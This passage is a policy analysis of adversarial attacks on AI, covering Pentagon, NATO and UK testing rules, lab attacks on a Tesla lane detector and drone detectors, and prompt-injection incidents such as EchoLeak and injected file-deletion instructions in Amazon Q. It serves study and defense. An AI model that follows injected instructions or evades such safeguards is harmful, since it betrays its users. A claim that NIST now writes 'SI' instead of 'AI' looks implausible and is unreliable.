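| Stage | Who acts | What they must do about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The service or agency developing the weapon | Use AI that can resist adversarial attacks and spoofing |
| Before formal development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Verify that plans exist for realistic tests, including "possible adversary actions" |
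| Testing | The service or agency, with the operational test office evaluating the weapons it oversees | Verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" |
| Before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Verify that the tests covered possible adversary actions and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| In service | The service or agency that owns the weapon | Watch for changes that call for new tests |

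The weak point is the phrase "according to design requirements", because those requirements may not cover adversarial attacks. Suppose one program requires its target classifier to stay 85 percent accurate when testers who know the model put printed patterns on the targets, and another requires 85 percent accuracy in dust, rain and darkness. Both classifiers can pass a test against their own requirements, although nobody has attacked the second. The second program would be neglecting its duty to design for adversarial attacks, but a reviewer would have to notice the missing requirement.

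The requirement to test against "adversary actions" only partly addresses adversarial machine learning. The Department of Defense defines "failure" to include the effects of enemy cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys, so the definition covers a weapon that an enemy has fooled. But armies have used jamming and decoys for decades, so a test with both would look realistic and could satisfy a reviewer even if it included no adversarial examples.

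The directive is also more specific about ordinary equipment than about AI. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI, the same official must work with the Chief Digital and AI Office on testable requirements for the five ethical principles and the 2022 plan. The directive makes minimum thresholds for risk and reliability a research priority but gives no numbers.

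Many systems are exempt from some or all of these checks. The review by senior officials covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected don't need it, and neither do several kinds of defensive weapon under human supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The separate section on testing applies to all the weapons the directive covers, and the waiver provision does not mention it.

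The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. But an unarmed drone may use AI to find targets for another weapon to attack. An enemy can then protect a tank by hiding it from the drone, without having to fool the weapon itself.

The directive requires a new review of a modified weapon if the countermeasures its designers expect from an enemy have changed substantially. It does not clearly require a review if researchers publish a new attack and nobody modifies the weapon. More testing would depend on the owner treating the attack as a change in the "operational environment."

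### Manuals for testers

Later documents gave testers more detail. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In 2025 the chief information officer published a guide to adapting the department's cybersecurity risk process to AI. Under that process, an official reviews a system's security controls and the remaining risk, then decides whether to authorize its use.

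Testers can use these documents to decide which questions to ask, but the authorizing official still has to decide how much risk to accept. NIST's taxonomy likewise leaves that decision to organizations. Authorization shows only that an official accepted the risk, so it is not evidence that the model resisted any particular attack.

### Orders from Congress

Congress has been more specific than the Pentagon about the kinds of attack it has in mind. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, it told the Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a bug bounty program, subject to funding, that would pay outsiders to find flaws in large general-purpose AI models. Congress also ordered a study, due within a year, of vulnerabilities in military uses of AI.

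The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, went further by giving the secretary of defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover threats including model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

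In a separate provision, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys from contractors and to put them into its procurement rules. Unlike an ethical principle, a contract could make a supplier responsible for a failed test.

Congress again let the Pentagon decide what standard systems must meet. Its list of threats also applies more to language models than to image classifiers, since prompt injection and jailbreaks have little to do with detecting tanks. A policy that covered only the listed threats could leave out stickers and camouflage patterns that fool image classifiers.

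### Security against speed

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named data poisoning and adversarial examples as threats to AI systems and said that the government was responsible for protecting the systems it relied on, especially for national security. It called for AI in safety-critical and homeland security uses to be "secure-by-design", meaning that developers build in protection from the start. It also said these systems should detect drops in performance and warn of possible attacks.

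The plan recommended a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and "adversarial robustness". It also called for the Pentagon to keep refining its responsible AI guidance and for the intelligence agencies to publish a standard on AI assurance. It named lead agencies for this work but set no deadlines or test scores, and it could not fund the work without Congress.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, emphasized rapid adoption instead. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the processes that could block this, and set up a way to waive requirements not set by law. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial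 intelligence*).

Thirty days is very little time to write new attacks for a model, so a tester would probably run only existing ones. The hijacking tests by NIST's AI center showed that testing with only existing attacks can make a system look much safer than it is.

The Pentagon has also cut the staff who check such tests. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the operational test office from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The office approves test plans for major weapons and evaluates whether the services have tested them properly.

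Congress's orders on attack resistance are harder to ignore than the 2020 principles, and Hegseth can't waive those orders. But he can change the directive's testing rules, which are department policy, and fewer people now check whether the services follow them.

### NATO's shared principles

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. Its principle of reliability is close to the American one but includes the word "robustness", which the Pentagon had dropped. Members agreed to test the "safety, security, and robustness" of their AI throughout its life, to protect it from interference, manipulation and sabotage, and to develop security certification that would include stress tests.

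NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI, which would draw on test centers in member countries. This could help small members that can't afford their own red teams. It could also give allies a reason to trust each other's systems, which matters when a drone from one country sends targets to a gun from another.

NATO's strategies are political commitments. Each member buys most of its own weapons and can certify them through its own procedures, so two countries can meet the same commitment with very different tests.

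### Britain's "must" and "should"

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also called JSP 936, applies well beyond weapons, to everything from autonomous vehicles to language models in personnel offices. It exempts search engines and low-risk office tools. Ministry staff must follow it from the start of any new project that uses AI.

One of its five ethical principles is that AI-enabled systems "must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The word "demonstrably" asks for evidence, which the American principle only implies. The ministry also explains that "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice, so a reader can see exactly which evidence a project has to produce:

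| Compulsory ("must") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|
| Analyze the safety and security hazards that the AI introduces | State clearly how well the AI has to perform |
| Record where the data came from and make sure the source is sound | Collect the data for final checks separately from the training data, where possible |
| Demonstrate the AI across its intended operating conditions, including "realistic edge cases" | Provide evidence that the testing was sufficient |
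| Demonstrate that it behaves safely outside those conditions | Bring older systems into line as far as possible |
| Monitor its performance in use | Explain the AI's outputs and how uncertain they are |

The Ministry of Defence requires projects to test their AI but only recommends that they show the tests were adequate. A team could use photographs of a few camouflaged vehicles as its edge cases and test no others. The person who accepts the risk would have to judge whether that was enough. The ministry deliberately provides no scale of dependability to help, and requires only that confidence in a system match the reliance people place on it.

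The ministry's rules discuss adversaries most clearly in the case where the military buys a robot designed for civilians. Staff must identify how military conditions differ from those the robot was designed for, then test the AI under military conditions. The ministry draws particular attention to "malign actions carried out by an adversary". For example, a delivery robot that works well among pedestrians who ignore it may fail when someone tries to confuse its cameras.

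Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a law firm's summary, says that projects should follow a "Secure by Design" approach that deals with adversarial threats. Suppliers also have to provide assurance for their AI products, including information about where the data came from.

Even the compulsory requirements are somewhat flexible. In a cover note, the ministry calls the rules "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for meeting them were still being developed. A team that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. If a requirement is impossible for a particular system, the team can depart from it after assessing the added risk. The ministry set no date by which every system must comply.

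This is more candid than the American directive, which requires the services to test for robustness but doesn't mention that the methods may be immature. It also makes a breach harder to prove, since a team with a plan and a signed risk assessment can say it is following the rules.

### Is anyone doing the tests?

There is little public evidence. Weapons test results are often secret because a list of successful attacks would help an enemy. Outsiders therefore have to rely on auditors, who have mostly examined simpler questions.

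In 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general checked how four parts of the military and two contractors protected their AI projects. Some had not enforced strong passwords, scanned for viruses or monitored their networks for unusual activity. These gaps can expose a model and its training data. The audit did not test models against adversarial examples.

In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Without that guidance, contracts were less likely to contain consistent requirements for security tests.

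The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office reported in January 2025 that more than 200 health workers and analysts had tested language models for possible use in military medicine, on tasks such as summarizing doctors' notes. They recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The exercise shows that the Pentagon can organize a large red-team test, but it was a pilot, and summarizing a doctor's notes is very different from identifying a tank whose crew is trying to hide it.

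## Were the attacks as real as the documents said?

People do attack AI systems, and some have made money from it. The attackers on record mostly used simple tricks such as wigs, masks and blurred pictures. The calculated attacks common in the research literature have occurred almost entirely in experiments, but several documents written for officials described these experiments as if they were real incidents. Officials were more accurate about defenses, which are still weak.

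### Experiments described as events

In the introduction to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that altered images "have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into lanes going in the opposite direction". They list two more "well-known cases": stop signs that a model misclassified as speed-limit signs, and people in glasses whom a system misidentified "in high-security settings". Most readers would assume these were real accidents and break-ins, but fifteen pages later the taxonomy states that many evasion attacks "were demonstrated only in research settings".

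The documents cite four papers for the three cases, and all four report experiments. The swerving car comes from *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), by Jing, Tang and colleagues. They tested one Tesla Model S, running 2018 software, in the mode that steers the car along its lane. They reverse-engineered the software to find the camera image that goes into the lane detector and the lane lines that come out. A search program then tried many small marks in the image to find one that a person would hardly notice but the detector would take for a lane line. In one road test, the mark was a single white sticker 1 centimeter wide and 1.5 meters long.

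The team then put false lane markings on the road at a crossroads, where the real lines break off. The car followed them into the oncoming lane, 5.1 meters (about 17 feet) off course, at about 25 miles per hour.

The Tesla test is stronger evidence than the stop-sign experiment, in which no vehicle acted on a wrong label. The researchers used an ordinary production car and had no inside knowledge of its model when they started. But "autonomous vehicles" is a misleading description of one car that a driver has to supervise. Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behavior and replied that drivers should still pay full attention.

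Jing and colleagues argued that a driver couldn't react in time. They calculated that the car left its lane in 0.918 seconds, while drivers need at least 1.2 seconds to respond to a surprise. The 0.918-second figure is almost certainly too low. To move 5.1 meters sideways in that time, a car that starts out driving straight would have to accelerate sideways at about 12 meters per second squared, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity and more than ordinary tires can manage. An attentive driver probably had more time than they calculated, though perhaps not enough to react.

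The other three papers offer less support. Two are by the researchers who put stickers on stop signs. The third, the Carnegie Mellon paper on printed eyeglass frames, also reports an experiment rather than a break-in at a secure site.

Others made the same kind of mistake before NIST. In a 2019 report for the Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. The two classifiers in the best-known experiment recognized only road signs, so neither could have output "green light". A year later, ENISA cited research on road signs as one of its "reported cases of malicious attacks". But in Wang and colleagues' test of commercial cars, published sign attacks nearly always failed.

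Some of the strongest language came from people who knew the research well. In May 2022 Andrew Moore, a former member of the National Security Commission on AI, told a Senate committee that defending AI from attack was "absolutely the place where the battle's being fought at the moment". *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) quotes this testimony but gives a calmer account of the evidence. It reports on a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held two months after Moore spoke, where participants agreed that attacks had occurred mostly in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep learning systems. They expected attacks to become more common, especially where criminals could make money or states could gain an advantage.

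### Why some researchers doubted the threat

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues found that many of the threats researchers were designing defenses against were unrealistic or contrived, according to Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues' *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Much of the research assumes, for example, that an attacker has to keep every change too small to notice. Real attackers can usually make obvious changes, such as knocking over a stop sign so that a car misses it.

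*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raises a similar doubt about how researchers measure robustness. They usually report the percentage of altered test images that a model still classifies correctly. It is unclear what that percentage means for a working product, where an attacker may have quite different options.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, tested whether the attacks were a real threat to military systems. One of them was Andrew Lohn, who had warned officials about the risks two years earlier in *Hacking AI*. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from an American system that combines cameras, radar and intercepted signals. They ruled out attacks from inside the American computer network, because an intruder who got that far could do more damage in other ways than by altering a few pixels. The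 enemy therefore had to change something in the physical world.

Their first experiment does not support the doubters. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. They varied what the attacker knew:

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
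| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The classifier was 73 percent accurate without an attack. Keeping everything secret preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy under attack, so an army can't count on secrecy for protection. Zhang and colleagues warned that the results could differ for other models and recommended that the Pentagon run such tests on the systems it uses.

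### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

Fooling a camera in the air was much harder. The RAND team attached printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed the Jeep from a drone at up to 400 feet as it drove through high desert. They designed the patches to fool three object detectors, with full knowledge of all three.

With the patches added to image files, the detectors found almost nothing. The printed patches had much less effect. From 100 feet up, they made two of the detectors mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch the ground, a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field, which is too large for any vehicle to carry.

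They also calculated that a patch with a 99 percent success rate would still let the system identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. Video typically has about 30 frames a second, and the patch would fail in one frame out of a hundred. But neighboring frames look nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The detections would then come in clusters, with longer gaps in which the vehicle could get away.

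For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. The detector's score, which covers both finding vehicles and identifying their type, fell from 57 to 32 percent when a reflector sat on each vehicle. Reflectors in random places had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score returned to 56 percent. The bright spots would also draw attention to the vehicles the enemy wanted to hide.

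Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon "than academic research implies", and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective options. For example, someone with the right transmitter can fill a radar image with false information that deceives people as well as AI.

The conclusion is convincing for aircraft that watch from far away but weaker at close range, since the patches had some effect at 100 feet. A ground robot sees its surroundings from much closer than that, as does an attack drone just before it hits its target. The team also did not study decoys, which an enemy could use to make a detector report tanks that aren't there until its operators stop trusting it. DARPA's SABER program, which began about two years later, will test both ground vehicles and aircraft.

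Ordinary hacking may be a bigger danger to military AI than patches or decoys. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that an attacker who already has access to a network can often attack an AI system more easily by conventional means than with adversarial examples. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. It still recommends that testers attack the AI itself, since cyber defense doesn't prevent physical attacks such as painting a tank to fool the system.

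### What criminals do instead of calculus

Most research on evasion assumes that attackers use a model's gradients to calculate how to change an input. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched for real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or used gradients.

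They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The detector uses deep learning, and a human analyst decides on pages it can't classify with confidence. Vassilev and colleagues report that the team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages, while Apruzzese and colleagues put the number of such pages at about 9,000 for July 2022 alone. The criminals had cropped, masked or blurred the images on their pages. These tricks are decades old and require no knowledge of the model.

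The 100 pages don't show how common evasion is. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only a small part of the material closely, and they started from pages the detector had classified with low confidence. Their sample would therefore have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, which is what a skilled attacker using gradients would aim for. Apruzzese's presentation of the work closed with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

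The team also explained why simple methods work better. An attacker has to get past a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the early ones block people who send large numbers of messages to see what gets through. Few messages reach the deep learning models in the last layer. A black-box attack also requires learning from each attempt, which is hard for a spammer because the filter doesn't respond immediately.

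Expertise can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Research papers rarely measure the cost of this expertise. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave the cost of an attack or defense in dollars, and none counted people's time.

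Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that security staff gave these defenses low priority because the attackers they faced used simple tactics. That fits the earlier Microsoft interviews, in which few organizations had tools to protect their models. The commission saw the lack of tools as neglect, but some of those organizations may have sensibly spent their money elsewhere.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intruders. An outsider can't see such a model's weights or query it freely, and network traffic must follow strict rules, which limits what an attacker can change. The paper's claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients comes from earlier work by Apruzzese, so it adds little independent evidence.

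Hyrum Anderson, one of the doubters, co-wrote the phishing study and later the NIST taxonomy, which describes the study in its section on real attacks.

### Real fraud and staged attacks

The best evidence of real attacks concerns fraud. ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, but the count doesn't show how many succeeded. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

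The other main record of attacks is ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques and cases run by MITRE. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, Microsoft and others released in October 2020. The National Security Commission cited the matrix when it wrote about the threat. ATLAS helps defenders learn what is possible, but many of its entries describe tests by researchers, so the number of entries is not a count of crimes.

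The table sorts the cases from Vassilev and colleagues' section on real-world evasion. The last four rows come from ATLAS.

| Target | Attacker | Method | Real attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me face recognition | People seeking unemployment benefits | Masks, deepfakes, wigs, pictures of other people | Yes |
| Phishing-site detector | Criminals | Cropped, masked or blurred images | Yes |
| Detector of malware traffic | Researchers at Palo Alto Networks | Evasion of a deep learning model | No |
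| Detector of web addresses that malware generates | Researchers at Palo Alto Networks | Evasion of the detector | No |
| Cylance malware detector | Researchers | One method that worked on many files | No |
| Proofpoint email filter | Researchers | Practice on a copy of the model | No |

The researchers' tests still matter because they show that weaknesses found in the laboratory also exist in security products that Cylance and Proofpoint sold to customers. The tests don't show that criminals were exploiting those weaknesses.

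Whether the first two rows count as adversarial machine learning depends on the definition. NIST's definition covers any modified input that makes a model misbehave, so a wig qualifies. ENISA's 2020 definition would exclude a wig because it required changes that the human eye can't see. Under the broad definition, attacks have been common since spammers first misspelled words to get past filters. Musser and colleagues point out that it can also be hard to tell a worrying attack from harmless or even expected behavior, such as wearing sunglasses to make face recognition harder. A document can therefore use the broad definition to show that attacks are common, then switch to the narrow one to show that they are alarming. The NIST taxonomy comes close to this by opening with the swerving car and later giving wigs as its main example of real evasion.

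### Prompt injection

Chatbots and AI agents have made the doubters' argument less reassuring. If real attackers prefer easy methods that require no knowledge of the model, prompt injection suits them well, because they can do it by writing an ordinary sentence.

Two events in 2025 showed that these attacks could affect products in use outside the laboratory. In June, Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that could have let a single email make the assistant leak a company's data. Researchers at Aim Security had found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and said no customers were affected. In July, an intruder inserted instructions to delete users' files into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant, Q. Amazon said an error had kept the instructions from running.

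The first was a vulnerability that researchers found in a product many companies used. The second was a real attack, though it failed. The intruder got the instructions into the product through a poorly secured code repository, which supports the view that attackers will combine ordinary hacking with attacks on the model. Neither event shows how often prompt injection succeeds against the public. In the red-teaming contest that NIST's AI center reported on, participants hijacked all 13 leading models they attacked, so criminals have no technical reason to avoid trying prompt injection.

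### How well defenses work now

Defenses for image models have improved slowly. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 46 percent in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper to about 75 percent in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, or about three percentage points a year. CIFAR-10 is one of the easiest tests in the field. The two results come from different attacks, so the real improvement may be larger or smaller.

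Both figures apply to small changes spread over a tiny picture, so they don't show how a model would handle a sticker or a painted pattern. An error rate of one in four may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but not for an identity check that a criminal can attempt a hundred times.

New defenses have often failed under serious attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports getting around seven of the nine defenses accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers later tried using an image generator to clean each picture before it is classified, but an attacker who accounts for the cleaning step can defeat that too.

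The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks beat most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although most developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The developers had tested against fixed sets of known attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense.

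Experts disagree about how easily an owner can repair a model after an attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote that updating a model against a particular attack is often trivial once someone notices it, and their radar detector recovered almost completely. Musser and colleagues warned that a repair may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may be impossible. Both can be right, because training a detector to handle one kind of reflector is much easier than protecting it against everything an enemy might put on a vehicle.

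Speed is important in countering these attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared the problem to radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and gained an advantage by replacing its own faster. They estimated that a software update could reach the field within hours, but that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks. Noticing the attack could take any length of time, depending on luck and how often people check the results.

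### Which official claims held up

JASON's 2017 statement that there would "always be pockets which are misclassified" has held up well. Nobody has built an image classifier without such pockets, even for CIFAR-10. DARPA was also right in 2019 that attackers were ahead, and results for language models suggest they still are.

In 2021, the National Security Commission claimed that the threat "is not hypothetical." That was true of fraud and spam, but the commission was writing about national security, and there is no confirmed public case of an enemy fooling a military classifier with an adversarial example. The commission's evidence supported the narrower claim that researchers could defeat commercial products and that few organizations were prepared.

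NIST based its warnings about weak defenses on a long series of defenses that had been broken, and later work has supported those warnings. Its summary of the threat is less reliable. Vassilev and colleagues write that the "sophistication and impacts" of attacks "have been increasing steadily", but the real attacks in their section on evasion all date from 2020 to 2022, and none was technically sophisticated. Those cases can't show a steady rise in sophistication or impact.

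The lack of known military cases is weak evidence of safety, because an army that fools an enemy's drone has good reason to keep quiet about it, and the drone's owner may never learn why it missed the target. DARPA described the risk to fielded systems as "largely unknown", which is more accurate than the claims that the battle is already under way.

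## What do the documents mean by robustness?

The documents all define a robust AI system as one that keeps working well when conditions change, but they differ on whether an attack counts as such a change. Some include both attacks and natural changes such as fog. DARPA's GARD program counted only attacks, while NIST's general framework and the EU AI Act mostly cover attacks under security. A model with the same test results can therefore count as robust under one document but not another.

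Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develop standards together. Their AI glossary, *Information technology* (2022), treats robustness, reliability and resilience as separate concepts. Their series on testing began with *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, included robustness in its AI principles under *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. NIST defined the word in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework.

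| Document | Wording | Ordinary change of conditions | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC glossary and testing series | "under any circumstances" | Covered | Covered |
| OECD principle | "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" | Covered | Covered by implication, with security in the same principle |
| NIST Risk Management Framework | "under a variety of circumstances" | Covered | Mostly under "secure and resilient" |
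| NIST attack taxonomy | "adversarial robustness" | Outside its subject | Covered |
| GARD | "Robustness against Deception" | Excluded | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults | Covered | Under cybersecurity |

### "Under any circumstances"

ISO/IEC's definition is the broadest, and a note in the 2021 report extends it to hardware failure. No system could meet it literally. A camera-based classifier, for example, can't work in total darkness. The definition is usable only once someone lists the circumstances that matter.

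The conditions that ISO/IEC's robustness documents cover include attacks. In 2021 ISO/IEC called adversarial examples a sign of built-in errors in neural networks that are "not simple to 'fix'". The second part of the series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers conditions that can "naturally or adversarially change".

An older engineering definition of robustness would not have covered adversarial images. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, from an online guide to systems engineering, quotes a 2010 standard under which a robust system works correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". An adversarial image is usually a valid input, and an attacker can present it under normal conditions.

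A draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), divides robustness into two kinds. *In-domain robustness* concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended use, such as a bad microphone for software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany. *Out-of-domain robustness* concerns conditions outside the intended use, such as a speaker of Austrian German. ISO/IEC counts resistance to adversarial examples as in-domain, so a developer can't dismiss an attack as outside the system's intended use.

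The ISO/IEC draft limits adversarial examples to "slight perturbations" and measures resistance by the share of inputs a model gets wrong when no change exceeds a fixed size. This approach suits the faint patterns used in laboratory tests but not a large sticker. It suits prompt injection even less, because a sentence hidden in a web page has no obvious size and the attack may result in a stolen file rather than a wrong label.

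None of these ISO/IEC documents is binding in Europe. The European edition of the 2021 report, approved in December 2023, is a technical report, although *Lost in Vagueness* calls the 2021 report a harmonised standard. Following it gives a company no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The third part of the series was still a draft in mid-2026.

### NIST's Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that Congress ordered NIST to write, and it applies to AI of any kind. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The two most relevant to robustness are "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". The other five concern safety, accountability, explanations of how a system works, privacy and fairness.

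NIST places robustness, along with accuracy, under "valid and reliable", which it treats as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It takes its definition from ISO/IEC's glossary, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022). A robust system maintains its performance under "a variety of circumstances", a weaker requirement than maintaining it under any circumstances. NIST also calls this property "generalizability". It includes unanticipated uses, and NIST asks that a system in an unexpected setting at least minimize harm to people.

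NIST discusses adversarial examples and data poisoning two headings later, under "secure and resilient", together with the theft of models and training data. It defines resilience as the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. Security includes resilience but also covers avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks.

The definition of robustness doesn't strictly exclude attacks, since an attack is a circumstance, and NIST writes that resilience "relates to robustness" and extends to adversarial use of a model or its data. Dealing with adversarial examples requires knowledge of both models and security, but an organization that works through the list may not recognize this. It will probably give robustness to the people who built the model and security to the people who protect its computers. The builders may then test the model on new data without attacking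 it, while the security staff check passwords and software updates.

Separate headings also keep a system's good performance in bad weather from hiding poor performance under attack. NIST warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, but it leaves the minimum threshold for each characteristic to human judgment.

NIST's specialists in attacks use "robustness" differently from the framework. In slides on the 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev reproduced the framework's seven characteristics and gave "Accuracy vs. Adversarial Robustness" as an example of a trade-off between them. Adversarial robustness isn't one of the seven. It belongs under "secure and resilient", while the framework puts its own "robustness" under "valid and reliable".

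NIST is revising both the framework and the taxonomy. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a new version is in progress, and the White House asked for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That request doesn't affect robustness or security. On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next taxonomy, with comments due by December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately (NIST, 2026). NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

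### Average cases and worst cases

DARPA's GARD program divided the subject in the opposite way from the framework, covering attacks and excluding general robustness to noise. There is a good mathematical reason to separate the two, whatever they are called.

Suppose a test allows 1,000 different small changes to each of 100 pictures, and exactly one change to each picture fools the model. The model's accuracy is 99.9 percent on average when the changes are picked at random, but zero when an attacker can find the one that fools it for each picture.

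In symbols, let x be an input, y its correct label, δ a permitted change and f(x + δ) the model's answer. The square brackets equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

average-case accuracy = average over x and random δ of [f(x + δ) = y]

worst-case accuracy = average over x of the minimum over all permitted δ of [f(x + δ) = y]

The worst-case figure is a minimum, so it can't be higher than the average over the same set of changes. The gap between them depends on the model and the number of input values.

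In the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker's changes had about 387 times the effect of typical random changes of the same size. The classifier had 150,000 input values and weights of 0.01, so an attacker who changed each value by 0.007 shifted the weighted sum by 10.5. If the direction of each change is random, the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,000, or about 0.027.

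Suppose a shift of 1 is enough to change this classifier's answer. Random noise would have to produce a shift 37 times its typical size, which won't happen in any feasible test, but an attacker can produce the same shift with less than a tenth of the permitted change. A tester could therefore try a billion noisy pictures without seeing a failure and still learn almost nothing about attacks.

A model that resists attackers may still fail in bad weather. For example, a developer may train a model to resist any change of up to 8 in each of a picture's color values, on a scale of 0 to 255. Thick fog can change most of the picture by much more than that, so the training doesn't cover it. The worst case in a test is only the worst of the changes the test allows, which may not include fog.

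In the 2023 part of the series, ISO/IEC distinguished demonstrating robustness, which requires only statistics, from proving it, which requires formal analysis of the network. Most such proofs are *local*. For example, a proof might show that a model still recognizes one particular photograph of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, but it would not cover other photographs. A *global* proof covers every possible input, but someone must define which inputs are meaningful. That is feasible for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs have clear physical meanings, but much harder for the pixels of an image.

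Without a proof of robustness, testers can only run attacks and count the failures. Their result is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may find failures that theirs missed. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft suggests several attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method from 2014. A tester who used only that one-step attack could report accuracy well above the true worst case.

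### One system under six definitions

A hypothetical system monitors a highway through roadside cameras and closes a lane when it detects an obstacle. It classifies 95 percent of clean pictures correctly and 88 percent of pictures taken in fog. When testers who know the model make small, calculated changes to the pictures, accuracy falls to 12 percent. We assume the system is high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a safety component in managing road traffic.

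| Definition | 88% in fog | 12% under attack | Is the system robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC draft, with a permitted drop of 10 points | Passes | Fails | To fog, but not to attack |
| OECD principle | Probably acceptable | Probably an unreasonable risk | Probably not |
| NIST Risk Management Framework | Acceptable if the owner judges it so | A failure of security | Yes, but it isn't secure |
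| NIST attack taxonomy | Not considered | Low adversarial robustness | No |
| GARD | Not considered | Below the first-phase goal | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Probably acceptable | Probably a failure of cybersecurity | Probably, but it still breaks the law |

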